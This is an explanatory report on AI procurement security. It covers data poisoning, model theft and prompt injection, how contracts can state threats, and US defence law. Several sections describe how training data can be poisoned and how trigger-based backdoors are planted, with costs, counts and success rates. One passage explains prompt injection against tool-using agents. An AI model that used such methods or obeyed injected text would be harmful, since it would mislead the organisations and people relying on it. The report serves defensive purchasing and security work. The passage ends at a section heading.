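# Security Threats in AI Procurement: Data Poisoning, Model Theft and the Contract Terms Meant to Address Them

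## How AI systems are bought and where they can be attacked

AI procurement is how an organisation obtains an artificial intelligence system, or access to one, from an outside supplier. Much like other technology purchases, it begins with a statement of what the buyer needs, proceeds through bids and a contract, and ends after some years of use. Government buyers in particular now include security requirements in this process, and these often address two attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. In model theft, an attacker copies the model, either by taking the files that hold its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by sending it enough queries to build an imitation from its answers.

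*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) puts the US Department of Defense's fiscal 2026 portfolio of AI and autonomous systems at $13.4 billion. Most purchases are far smaller, and their contracts contain few security terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined more than a thousand AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 3.0% of the provisions dealt with cybersecurity, while 77% were standard boilerplate. These shares are a rough measure, since the boilerplate may include general security duties. But some of these contracts run for a decade or more, so a gap at signature can last a long time. Agencies also acquire AI without setting out to buy it, when they renew broader technology contracts that now include AI features.

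### From raw data to a running model

Different organisations often collect the data for an AI system, train the model, deploy it and build the application on top, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign counterparts, divides this supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. An attacker can therefore reach a buyer through a company the buyer has never dealt with.

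The developer of a general-purpose language model starts by copying text from a wide range of public sources, so anyone who can publish or edit pages there may be able to insert material into the training set. Private datasets can leak, and developers often keep them in one place for convenience. A common way to check downloaded data is to compare its hash, a short number computed from the file, with the publisher's. If the two match, the buyer has the same file that the publisher released. As New Zealand's NCSC points out, a match does not rule out changes made before publication.

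Pre-training comes next. A program feeds the data to the model, usually with the task of predicting the next fragment of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve later predictions. At this stage an attacker could change the training code instead of the data. Vassilev and colleagues count the random number generator and third-party libraries among the exposed parts, and they see particular danger when a company outsources training to a party with more computing power. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. From this stage on, the weights are also valuable enough to steal.

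Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training. Developers train the model on example answers written by people, then on people's comparisons of competing answers, to make it useful and to curb harmful output. A customer can later fine-tune the model again for its own work. Fine-tuning datasets are small and carefully chosen, but anyone who can alter them can alter the model's behaviour. An attacker can also use related techniques to restore abilities the developer tried to suppress.

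The finished model is a set of files. Some file formats hold only the model's numerical weights, while others can also carry code that runs when someone loads the model. An attacker who hides code in these files can gain access to the buyer's computers without changing the model's answers. New Zealand's NCSC cites 2025 research in which infected model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without triggering the platforms' security checks. The NCSC recommends weights-only formats and says they rarely have significant downsides, which makes them one of the easier things for a buyer to request.

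The developer may then run the model on its own servers and sell access through an API, a programming interface that other software calls over the internet, or it may release the weights for others to install and run. Either way, the weights are stored on a machine alongside any usage records the operator keeps, and an intruder or a dishonest employee could copy both.

Once deployed, the model receives queries, often along with documents or web pages that the application fetches. An attacker with an ordinary user account can collect the model's answers in order to copy it, or try to extract pieces of its training data. An attacker who can edit a document that the application fetches may not need an account. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence on a web page can work as a command, which is called prompt injection. If the application can also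 send email or run code, prompt injection can do much more damage than causing a wrong answer.

### Three kinds of purchase

How much of this a buyer can see for itself depends on what it buys. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, wrote its advice on using AI for both organisations that host a system themselves and those that use a third party's. When drafting a contract's security terms, it helps to treat a model made or adapted for one buyer as a separate case, because the buyer's own data goes into it.

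| | Hosted model | Open-weight model installed by an integrator | Model trained or fine-tuned for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Vendor | Original developer, who seldom publishes it | Buyer and contractor hold the buyer's data; the developer of any base model holds the rest |
| Weights | Vendor | Public; the integrator or buyer runs a copy | Contractor, buyer or both, depending on the contract |
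| Logs of use | Vendor; the buyer has only what its own software records | Whoever runs the servers | Whoever runs the servers; the contractor also has the training records |

With a hosted model, the buyer pays for a service. The vendor receives every query, including any case files the buyer's staff paste in, and decides how long to keep them unless the contract specifies a period. The buyer can test the answers but cannot examine the weights. The vendor bears most of the loss if a thief copies the weights, but the buyer does if the thief copies the query logs. Lugo and Davis give GenAI.mil, a generative AI service for the US military, as an example of buying through licences and commercial platforms.

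An integrator is a contractor that assembles a working system from other companies' parts. It might download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, install it on the buyer's servers and connect it to the buyer's documents. Because the original weights are public, a clause against stealing them has no use until someone fine-tunes the model on private data. The concern is instead that the model may have been compromised before the download, and usually neither the integrator nor the buyer can inspect the training data. The buyer does gain considerable control, since it can test the exact files it will run, keep them unchanged and hold all the logs. Lugo and Davis expect military systems that must work in the field, with poor connections or none, to need AI installed on the equipment itself. The programme office must then handle integration, verification and upgrades.

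A model trained or fine-tuned for a buyer combines the buyer's property with the supplier's. Suppose a hospital pays a contractor to fine-tune a model on the hospital's letters to patients. A persistent user may be able to extract parts of those letters from the model, so the weights need much the same protection as the letters. The contractor can document the data it added but may know very little about the data used to train the base model. If the contractor fine-tunes the model on a vendor's hosted service, the new weights may never leave that vendor, even if the hospital believes it owns them.

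### What ordinary software security leaves out

Much of protecting an AI system is ordinary computer security. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* adapts the agency's existing catalogue of security controls, on the view that AI security is closely tied to the security of the computers it runs on. Encryption, access limits and monitoring for intruders protect model weights much as they protect payroll records. If a vendor neglects these controls, measures specific to AI will not make up for it.

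*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) divides the data side of an AI system into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, APIs and software development kits. The study found that existing practices can mitigate many of the risks to these components but fall short against poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. For example, access controls keep outsiders out of a developer's storage, but they don't stop the developer from collecting a poisoned web page, and encryption then protects that page along with the rest of the data.

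Models are also hard to inspect afterwards. A reviewer can read conventional source code and follow what it will do with a given input, but nobody can do the same with a model's enormous number of weights, which are learned from data. Buyers therefore have to rely largely on tests, which cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Vassilev and colleagues report that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

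Lugo and Davis took two invented programmes, one conventional and one AI, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software and checked what the official guidance would require of each. The conventional programme was a flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes. The AI system combines images, radar and intelligence reports to recommend targets. For the flight planner, ordinary version records were generally enough to trace a release back to its parts. For the targeting system, the guidance was strong on general cybersecurity but did not clearly require a record linking each release to its datasets, training settings and weights. Without that record, a team investigating a bad recommendation might be unable to tell whether someone had exploited the code, poisoned the data or compromised the model. A single analyst made the judgements from documents, not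 real purchases, so the study does not show how often programmes have this problem in practice.

The vendor of a hosted model can replace its weights without visibly changing the service, and the buyer's test results then apply to a model that is no longer running. An installed model stays the same, but its accuracy can still fall as the documents and questions it receives diverge from its training data.

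### What the buyer can demand, and when

A buyer's bargaining position changes over the course of a purchase. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, covers the stages of a purchase in order. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, and it leaves most of the contract wording to the agencies. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued an AI acquisition rule at the start of October 2026 for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking.

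**Requirement.** Before any vendor is involved, the buyer decides what it needs and what could go wrong. OMB wants people from several specialisms to draw up a first list of risks, and suggests including experts in cybersecurity, data and law. Every option is still open, including the choice among the three kinds of purchase, so an agency that must hold its own logs can rule out a hosted model at no cost. During the market research that follows, the buyer can ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use.

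**Solicitation.** The solicitation is the document that invites bids. It is the best place to set requirements for training data, testing or storage, because every bidder then has to price them. Some buyers can't freely set their own terms. Many British public bodies buy through framework agreements, which are contracts with terms already in place, and Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* tells them to check that the framework permits any amendment they want. American states often adopt a contract that another state has negotiated. This saves effort, but the Federation of American Scientists observes that it also commits many jurisdictions to the same terms, including weak ones.

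Vendors are still competing while a buyer evaluates bids, so the buyer has some leverage to request evidence or access. OMB requires agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable and suggests they consider doing so on government-owned machines. Agencies may be able to test the actual files of an open-weight model, but they generally test a hosted model by sending queries and judging the replies.

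**Award.** The contract must include everything the buyer will want later before it is signed. Under the memorandum, the agency's independent evaluations must use data the agency has defined. The vendor should not have access to that data, since it could use it to prepare the system for the tests. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to finish the evaluations. If the vendor runs the tests instead, the results should contain enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce them, where practicable. Contracts must also permanently bar the use of non-public agency data and the system's outputs to train commercial or public models unless the agency explicitly consents.

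**Acceptance.** At acceptance, the buyer checks what has been delivered and decides whether to pay. If the model is installed or custom, the buyer can examine its files, training records and perhaps an inventory of components. A buyer of a hosted service can check little beyond how it behaves at the time. OMB lists no separate acceptance stage, but an agency official must formally authorise any system run by the agency, or by a contractor on its behalf, before it is deployed. The official can refuse authorisation if the evidence is inadequate.

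**Operation.** Once the system is in use, the buyer's rights are mostly those it wrote into the contract. OMB gives quarterly and twice-yearly evaluations as examples of regular monitoring. It encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. It also asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features. These terms address changes the vendor makes to a model already in use. The memorandum's wording makes them optional, which is surprising given how much of the earlier testing depends on them. Agencies have another chance to add them at renewal, because the memorandum also applies when an agency extends an older contract.

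**Exit.** When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it has to settle the format of its data, the date its access ends and the transfer of anything it has a right to keep. The memorandum's closeout provisions are mainly meant to keep a buyer from becoming dependent on one vendor. Theft is a separate concern, because the contractor may still hold copies of query logs, training data and weights that carry traces of that data. If the contract never required their deletion, the buyer has little to bargain with by this stage.

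## How buyers state the threats a system must withstand

Bidders can price a security requirement only if they know what they must do to meet it. "The system shall withstand data poisoning" is too vague for that. One bidder might read it as a promise about every web page in the base model's training data, which no supplier could keep, while another might read it as a promise to scan a few files. Both could sign, and if the model later malfunctioned, the buyer would have no agreed standard to hold either of them to.

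A threat statement is the part of a requirement that specifies what the supplier must protect, from whom, against what kind of access and how well.

### The parts of a threat statement

Buyers can take most of the vocabulary for stating threats from Vassilev and colleagues, whose catalogue sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

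The statement begins with the **asset**, such as the weights, a set of fine-tuning records, the query logs or the system's accuracy at a particular job. The attacker's **goal** comes next, and may be to stop the system working (availability), make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker (integrity) or learn something secret from it (privacy). For generative systems, which produce text or images, the catalogue adds misuse, where someone gets round the restrictions on harmful uses. Copying a model through queries counts as a privacy attack because researchers in this field use "privacy" to cover secrets about the model as well as about people. A procurement officer who takes the word to mean only personal data could easily miss this threat.

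**Access** is what the attacker can control or query. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish whether the attacker can control some of the training data, the model itself, the inputs it receives in use or its source code, and whether the attacker can send it queries and see the answers. They also ask whether an attacker who can alter training examples can alter their labels, the correct answers attached to them.

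**Knowledge** ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and uses the system as any customer would. Black-box attacks are the most practical, and testers use white-box attacks to assess the worst case. White-box knowledge can include the defences. Unless a requirement specifies that the attacker knows about them, a supplier can test its data filter against an attacker who doesn't know the filter exists.

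The attacker's **resources** are time, money, skilled staff and computing power. The catalogue has no heading for them, so buyers need another source, such as the scale of attackers that the research organisation RAND drew up for theft of model weights. The final items are the **measure** of success and its **threshold**, which turn a description of an attack into a test that a supplier can pass or fail. Vassilev and colleagues recommend no level of acceptable risk because it depends on the use, so the buyer has to choose one.

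### Rewriting "shall withstand data poisoning"

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads referral letters from outside clinics and marks each one urgent or routine. A contractor will fine-tune the model on 40,000 past letters that hospital staff have labelled. The hospital worries that someone will plant a phrase in those letters so that the model later marks any urgent letter containing the phrase as routine. The numbers below are invented. A real buyer would base them on its own records and experiments on similar models.

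| Part | The hospital's choice |
|---|---|
| Asset | The model's ability to recognise urgent letters |
| Goal | Make the model mark urgent letters as routine when they contain a chosen phrase |
| Access | Can alter the text and labels of up to 200 of the 40,000 records, and can later send letters containing the phrase |
| Knowledge | Knows the base model, the training settings and the contractor's data filters |
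| Resources | One month of work and enough computing for 20 trial training runs |
| Measure | The rise in the share of urgent letters marked routine when the phrase is added, on 1,000 letters held back from training |
| Threshold | 2 percentage points |

The hospital can now replace its original sentence with something like this:

> An evaluator who knows the contractor's training process and data filters may alter up to 200 of the 40,000 fine-tuning records, with at most one month of work and 20 trial training runs. The evaluator's chosen phrase shall not raise the share of urgent letters that the resulting model marks routine by more than 2 percentage points, measured on 1,000 letters held back from training.

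To test this, the evaluator plants a phrase in a copy of the records. The contractor runs its normal process, including its filters, on that copy, and the evaluator then gives the finished model the 1,000 letters with and without the phrase. The evaluator needs both results because the model will miss some urgent letters even without the phrase. If it misses 4% without the phrase and 5% with it, the hospital's main problem is the model's general accuracy.

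The access line probably deserves the most thought. A clinic controls the text of its letters, but hospital staff assign the labels, so a dishonest clinic would have to plant its phrase in correctly labeled letters. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. A records clerk could also change the labels, which makes the attack easier, but someone must still put the phrase into later letters to trigger the backdoor. The hospital's wording assumes an attacker who can both change labels and add the phrase to later letters, such as a clerk working with a clinic. A hospital that thought this unlikely could assume a weaker attacker and would probably get lower bids.

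The contract should also specify whether the count or the percentage of records applies. Two hundred records are 0.5% of 40,000, but if the hospital later expands the set to 100,000, 0.5% would be 500 records. The size of the test also matters. Two percentage points is 20 letters in a test of 1,000 but only one letter in a test of 50, where chance could decide whether the contractor gets paid.

Passing the test would show that the contractor's process can withstand the attacks the evaluator tried. The delivered model could still be poisoned, since somebody may have altered more than 200 of the real records or used another technique. The requirement covers only the fine-tuning data because a contractor can repeat a fine-tuning run several times but can't retrain someone else's base model to see what poisoned web pages would do. The hospital needs a separate requirement for the base model and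 will have to rely more on evidence about where that model came from.

### The catalogues buyers draw on

Few buyers will write their own list of attacks. NIST AI 100-2, a catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, is the most useful for describing an attacker. Its current final edition dates from March 2025. Solicitations can cite each attack by its identifier, such as NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning, which aims to change the model's answers on a few chosen inputs. But the index lists model extraction (recovering a model by querying it) only under predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. A language model buyer who copied the generative AI list would therefore omit it. The catalogue also leaves attacks on the underlying computers to conventional cybersecurity, so it does not cover copying a model's weights from a server.

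On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, which is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions as well as answering questions, and it has a new index for them. The draft also has a new number, SP 2400-102, and uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". Buyers should cite the March 2025 edition until NIST finalises the new one.

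MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It covers the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to impact, and draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by security testers. MITRE keeps adding to ATLAS, so a contract should state the date of the version it cites.

ATLAS describes attacks, but a contract mostly has to state the supplier's obligations. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, April 2025), connects the two. It divides a system into its operating environment, software platform, model and data, and matches the threats to each part with safeguards from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It also provides questions for assessors and describes the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A buyer worried about poisoned data could look up that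 threat to find which controls to require.

NIST's other project, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is built on the outcomes in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, which cover governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. It deals with securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. For most buyers, the relevant part is the one on securing AI systems, which is better suited to judging how well a supplier manages security than to defining an attacker. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December of that year.

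The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), version 2 of which is dated 14 July 2025, relies heavily on ATLAS. Its tables match threats at each stage of a system's life with controls that the department already uses. It lists poisoned datasets and compromised commercial products among the dangers of acquiring AI. It advises officials to write security standards into contracts and to hold suppliers to the same standards as the organisation that will run the system.

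The guide is advisory. The department's organisations can choose how to apply it, and they set their own risk tolerance, so two military buyers could follow the same table and ask the same supplier for very different things.

SAFE-AI and the Pentagon guide both lead a buyer towards a list of safeguards, which is easier to audit than a threat statement. An assessor can check in an afternoon whether a contractor logs access to its training data, but such controls don't keep out poisoned letters that arrive through the proper channel. The list is therefore most useful alongside a requirement like the hospital's, though none of the catalogues supplies a threshold for one.

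### Named attacks in US defence law

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, by the count in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Section 1512 covers the defence department's own policy on AI security, and section 1513 covers the AI security it must require from contractors.

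Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI across the department. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, names seven threats that the policy must address:

- model serialization attacks, in which an attacker hides harmful code in a model's files
- model tampering
- data leakage
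- adversarial prompt injection
- model extraction
- model jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions
- supply chain attacks

The list omits data poisoning, although "supply chain attacks" could cover it and the word "including" leaves room for other threats. It is also incomplete as a threat statement because it does not specify who the attackers are, what access they have or how far an attack must succeed before the system counts as having failed. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and adopt industry-recognised frameworks.

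Section 1513 names data poisoning, as a supply chain risk, along with tampering and the theft of AI systems or data. It requires the Secretary to develop a security framework and then make contractors follow it, by amending the department's procurement rules or by similar action. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers more parts of a threat statement than its companion does.

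It defines "covered" technology broadly, as an AI system the department acquires and all the components involved in developing and deploying it. These include source code, model weights, details of the methods, development data and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. This definition is straightforward for a model that a contractor builds from scratch, but for a commercial language model it could extend to the vendor's entire pre-training dataset, which the vendor may regard as its most valuable secret.

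The definition of who must comply is narrower, covering organisations that have a contract or other agreement with the department under which they develop, deploy, store or host the technology. If an integrator installs an open-weight model, the integrator is covered, but the company that trained the model may have no agreement with the department. The model's training data would then be covered technology, but no covered entity would be responsible for it. A flow-down clause, which makes a contractor impose the same duty on its subcontractors, would not help much because a company that only posts its weights online is not a subcontractor.

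Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. These two risks can differ greatly for the same system. Theft is a minor concern for an open-weight model because its weights are already public, but tampering with a copy that recommends military targets could be disastrous. A sensible framework would rate the two risks separately, although the law does not explicitly require this.

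The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memorandum to the department's buyers, defines these as systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, and excludes those for routine business such as payroll. That definition depends largely on what a system is for, whereas the requirements under Section 1513 depend on how capable a model is and who might want it. A leading commercial model could therefore need the strictest protection even if the department used it only to draft office memos.

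The law also limits these requirements. They must be narrowly tailored, as far as practicable, to the technology and to what each contractor does with it. The Secretary must consider their costs and benefits, and must specifically weigh slower AI development and deployment against reduced security risks. Contractors will presumably cite this provision whenever a requirement looks expensive. The argument for including it is that a military also takes a risk if it waits years for a perfectly protected system. The two are hard to compare because the harm from a month's delay is visible, while the benefit of preventing a theft is a guess about something that may never happen. Congress prescribed no method for comparing them, but it did ask that the trade-offs be transparent, so the department should at least have to explain its reasoning.

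Another part of the same act may make tailored requirements harder to write. It requires the department to harmonise its cybersecurity rules by June 2026 and to have ways of eliminating requirements "unique to single contracts", according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). The hospital's 200-record test would be such a requirement if a military buyer used it. A standard clause with blanks for the number of records and the threshold might satisfy both demands, since only the values would differ between contracts.

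### What has happened since

The 180 days under section 1512 ended on 16 June 2026. The Secretary also had to update Congress on section 1513 by that date, and a report on the department's AI security practices was due on 31 August. It is unclear whether the department met these deadlines. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published about three weeks before the August deadline, described the report as still to come. The law requires the department to send its findings to congressional committees but not to publish them, so the lack of a public report does not prove that the report is late.

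Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or for the change to procurement rules, though the framework must contain a plan with timelines and milestones. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a separate team has until June 2027 to complete a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, which must include security requirements and testing procedures. Contractors may end up with two sets of AI security requirements unless the department coordinates them.

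The bigger change has been to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's system for checking that contractors protect sensitive government information. Congress said in Section 1513 that the framework should, as far as feasible, extend existing ones, and it named CMMC. Under Phase 1 of CMMC, contractors assess themselves. Phase 2 would have required outside assessors to certify them from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July and began a 60-day review, according to *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026).

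Under the suspension, the Department of War told contracting officers to amend open solicitations as soon as practicable and to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change. Contractors must still comply with NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Buyers can still ask for self-assessments, and the department plans some assessments of its own.

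*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, justified the pause by saying the scheme was too hard on small and medium-sized companies and relied on checks at a single point in time, when security needs to be continuous. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half favoured the pause. Outside assessors, who would have earned money from Phase 2, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies acknowledged that this was unresolved. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposed loosening the standard. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network,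 2026) reports that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

If the department adds AI security to CMMC as it now stands, with the suspension in place, contractors will usually assess their own protection against data poisoning and weight theft. Davies's criticism of one-off checks is sound, especially for models that a vendor can replace overnight, but self-assessments can be just as infrequent, and the contractor has an interest in the result. The department could take other routes, because Section 1513 calls for using existing frameworks only as far as feasible.

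Congress may add to these duties in the fiscal 2027 act. A subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee includes an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme for the department and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The framework would also be numbered section 1512, so a contract that cites "section 1512" should give the year of the act. The reporting programme could help the people who write threat statements. They now rely heavily on published research and demonstrations, and reports from the department's own systems would show which attacks its contractors actually face.

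### Whether a list of threats goes out of date

A common objection to naming attacks in a contract is that attackers will invent new ones. NIST's revisions to its own catalogue support this. NIST published the first version in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025, and the draft of November 2026 concentrates on agents. At that rate, a ten-year contract signed in early 2024 could span half a dozen editions. In June 2026 NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI security rather than relying on a fixed set of defences. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI.

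The usual way to keep a contract's list of threats current is to cite the latest edition of a catalogue instead of copying out its contents. However, a clause that cites "the current edition of AI 100-2" may miss the next edition because NIST has changed the number, so it should add "or its successor". A clause that cites ATLAS could change the supplier's duties whenever MITRE adds an entry. Suppliers can't price attacks that nobody has described yet, so they will either refuse such a clause or charge for the uncertainty.

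The Pentagon currently holds contractors to Revision 2 of SP 800-171, although NIST has published Revision 3. Because the edition is fixed, contractors know what they have to do, but the department accepts an older standard.

When NIST adds an attack, the contract gains only a name and perhaps some suggested defences. Someone still has to specify the attacker's level of access and the threshold for passing. A workable compromise is to fix the edition at signature for any test the supplier must pass, and to require the supplier to review each new edition within, say, 90 days and report which additions affect the system. The parties can then agree new tests and prices at the next option period or renewal.

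Buyers can avoid much of the problem by describing the attacker instead of the technique. The hospital's requirement covers anyone who can alter 200 records, whatever method they use, so it will still make sense after researchers find a better way to choose which 200 to alter. The test, however, will become outdated, because an evaluator in 2026 can only try the methods known by then, and a model that passes may fail against the methods of 2029. The hospital can keep the same requirement for years, provided the contract lets it repeat the test with newer attacks.

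## How training data is poisoned

The hospital's requirement assumes an attacker who can alter 200 of 40,000 training records. Whether 200 is a sensible figure depends on how poisoning works and how little of it is enough. Buyers are most likely to hear that 250 documents are enough, a figure from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That figure is for an attack that makes a model write gibberish, and a more harmful attack at the same stage of training has needed far more documents.

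A poisoning attack begins when the attacker puts material where a developer will collect it, so the attacker does not have to break into the developer's computers. The material pairs some input with the output the attacker wants. During training, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make that output more likely after that input, just as it does with ordinary examples. Once the model is in use, somebody enters the input, knowingly or not, and gets the attacker's output.

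### Getting material into the training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two ways to poison training data collected from the web. The first targets datasets that are only lists of links, from which each developer downloads the files. If the registration of a domain on the list lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve different files to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, at roughly $60. The second way is to edit Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text.

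Wikipedia is only a small part of a language model's training data, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in one recent training set. They looked at comment sections across the web instead. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and simulated what would happen to a planted comment:

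- 3.4% of the pages carried comments.
- 71.9% of the planted comments were still there after software had reduced the pages to plain text.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated commenting software. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, did not work because their content never reached the plain text.

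The 0.13% figure is probably too high for a real attack. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they did not measure how many sites would block or delete the comments, and they tested only one developer's filters. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly's study averaged 1,680 tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one), so 250 comments may be far too few to poison a model.

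Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach, but developers often get it from contractors, data vendors or public repositories. An attacker could join a contractor's staff or offer a poisoned dataset. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of such attacks less than that of web poisoning. Developers of AI agents also often let one model browse websites or use software tools, record what it does, and train a second model on the recordings. Anyone who controls a page that the first model visits can influence what the second one learns.

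### What the poisoned examples teach

If the attacker only wants to make the model worse, the examples can be noise. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage through perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text:

> Δ(ε) = P(ε) / P(0) − 1

P(ε) is the perplexity, on clean text, of a model trained on data in which a share ε was poisoned, and P(0) is the perplexity of a matching model trained without poison. A result of 0.1 means that perplexity rose by 10%. The damage depends on the poisoned share, the size of the model and how far training has progressed. A buyer has a fair chance of noticing this kind of attack because serious damage shows up in ordinary accuracy tests.

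Other attackers want to change a model's answer to one question without affecting its other answers. Graf and colleagues wrote short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and mixed them into the pre-training data of several small models. They checked which company each model favoured in 20 new comparisons and averaged the results over three pairs of companies. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, favoured the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when the poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% when it made up 0.1%. The attack needs no special phrase, so it affects anyone who asks about the two companies.

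A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented backdoors as a weakness of the machine learning supply chain. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues planted a small one in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a white patch to one corner of images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. With a suitable mix of other data, the trained network read about 60% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Without the patch, it made this mistake at most 0.3% of the time. The network had learned a general rule about the patch and applied it to digits that never appeared with the patch in training.

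In the hospital's case, the planted phrase corresponds to the patch and "routine" to the 7. In a clean-label attack, such as one by a dishonest clinic, the model can learn the correct label from the letter's ordinary content, so it may ignore the phrase. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work that overcame this problem by making the natural features of the poisoned images harder to learn from. A clinic might try the same by writing vague letters.

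### The attacker's problem in formal terms

Let D be the developer's clean data and P the attacker's examples. Training on both produces a model M, and training on D alone would have produced M₀. T(x) is an input x with the trigger added, and B is the set of outputs the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then:

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker adds a limited number of examples to the training data. The attacker chooses them to make the trained model as likely as possible to produce a chosen output when an input contains a particular trigger. The examples must also leave the model's overall accuracy no more than a set amount below that of a model trained without them.

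The probability is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. The budget k limits the number of poisoned examples. The last condition keeps accuracy on normal inputs within a small margin δ of the clean model's, so that the buyer doesn't notice the attack. The same formula covers an attack on the model's answer about one subject if T leaves the input unchanged and x is limited to questions on that subject. An attacker who wants to degrade the model drops the accuracy condition.

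*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines success in much the same way but states the attacker's budget as a fraction of the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues use a fixed number. A buyer writing a limit into a contract also has to choose between a fraction and a fixed number.

The attacker has to choose P before training, without seeing the result. Finding the best P would mean retraining the model for every candidate, so experimenters usually write plausible examples and count how many they need. A more skilled attacker might need fewer, so a count that failed in an experiment can't be assumed safe. The 20 trial runs in the hospital's requirement let its evaluator search a little for a better P.

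### The 250-document study

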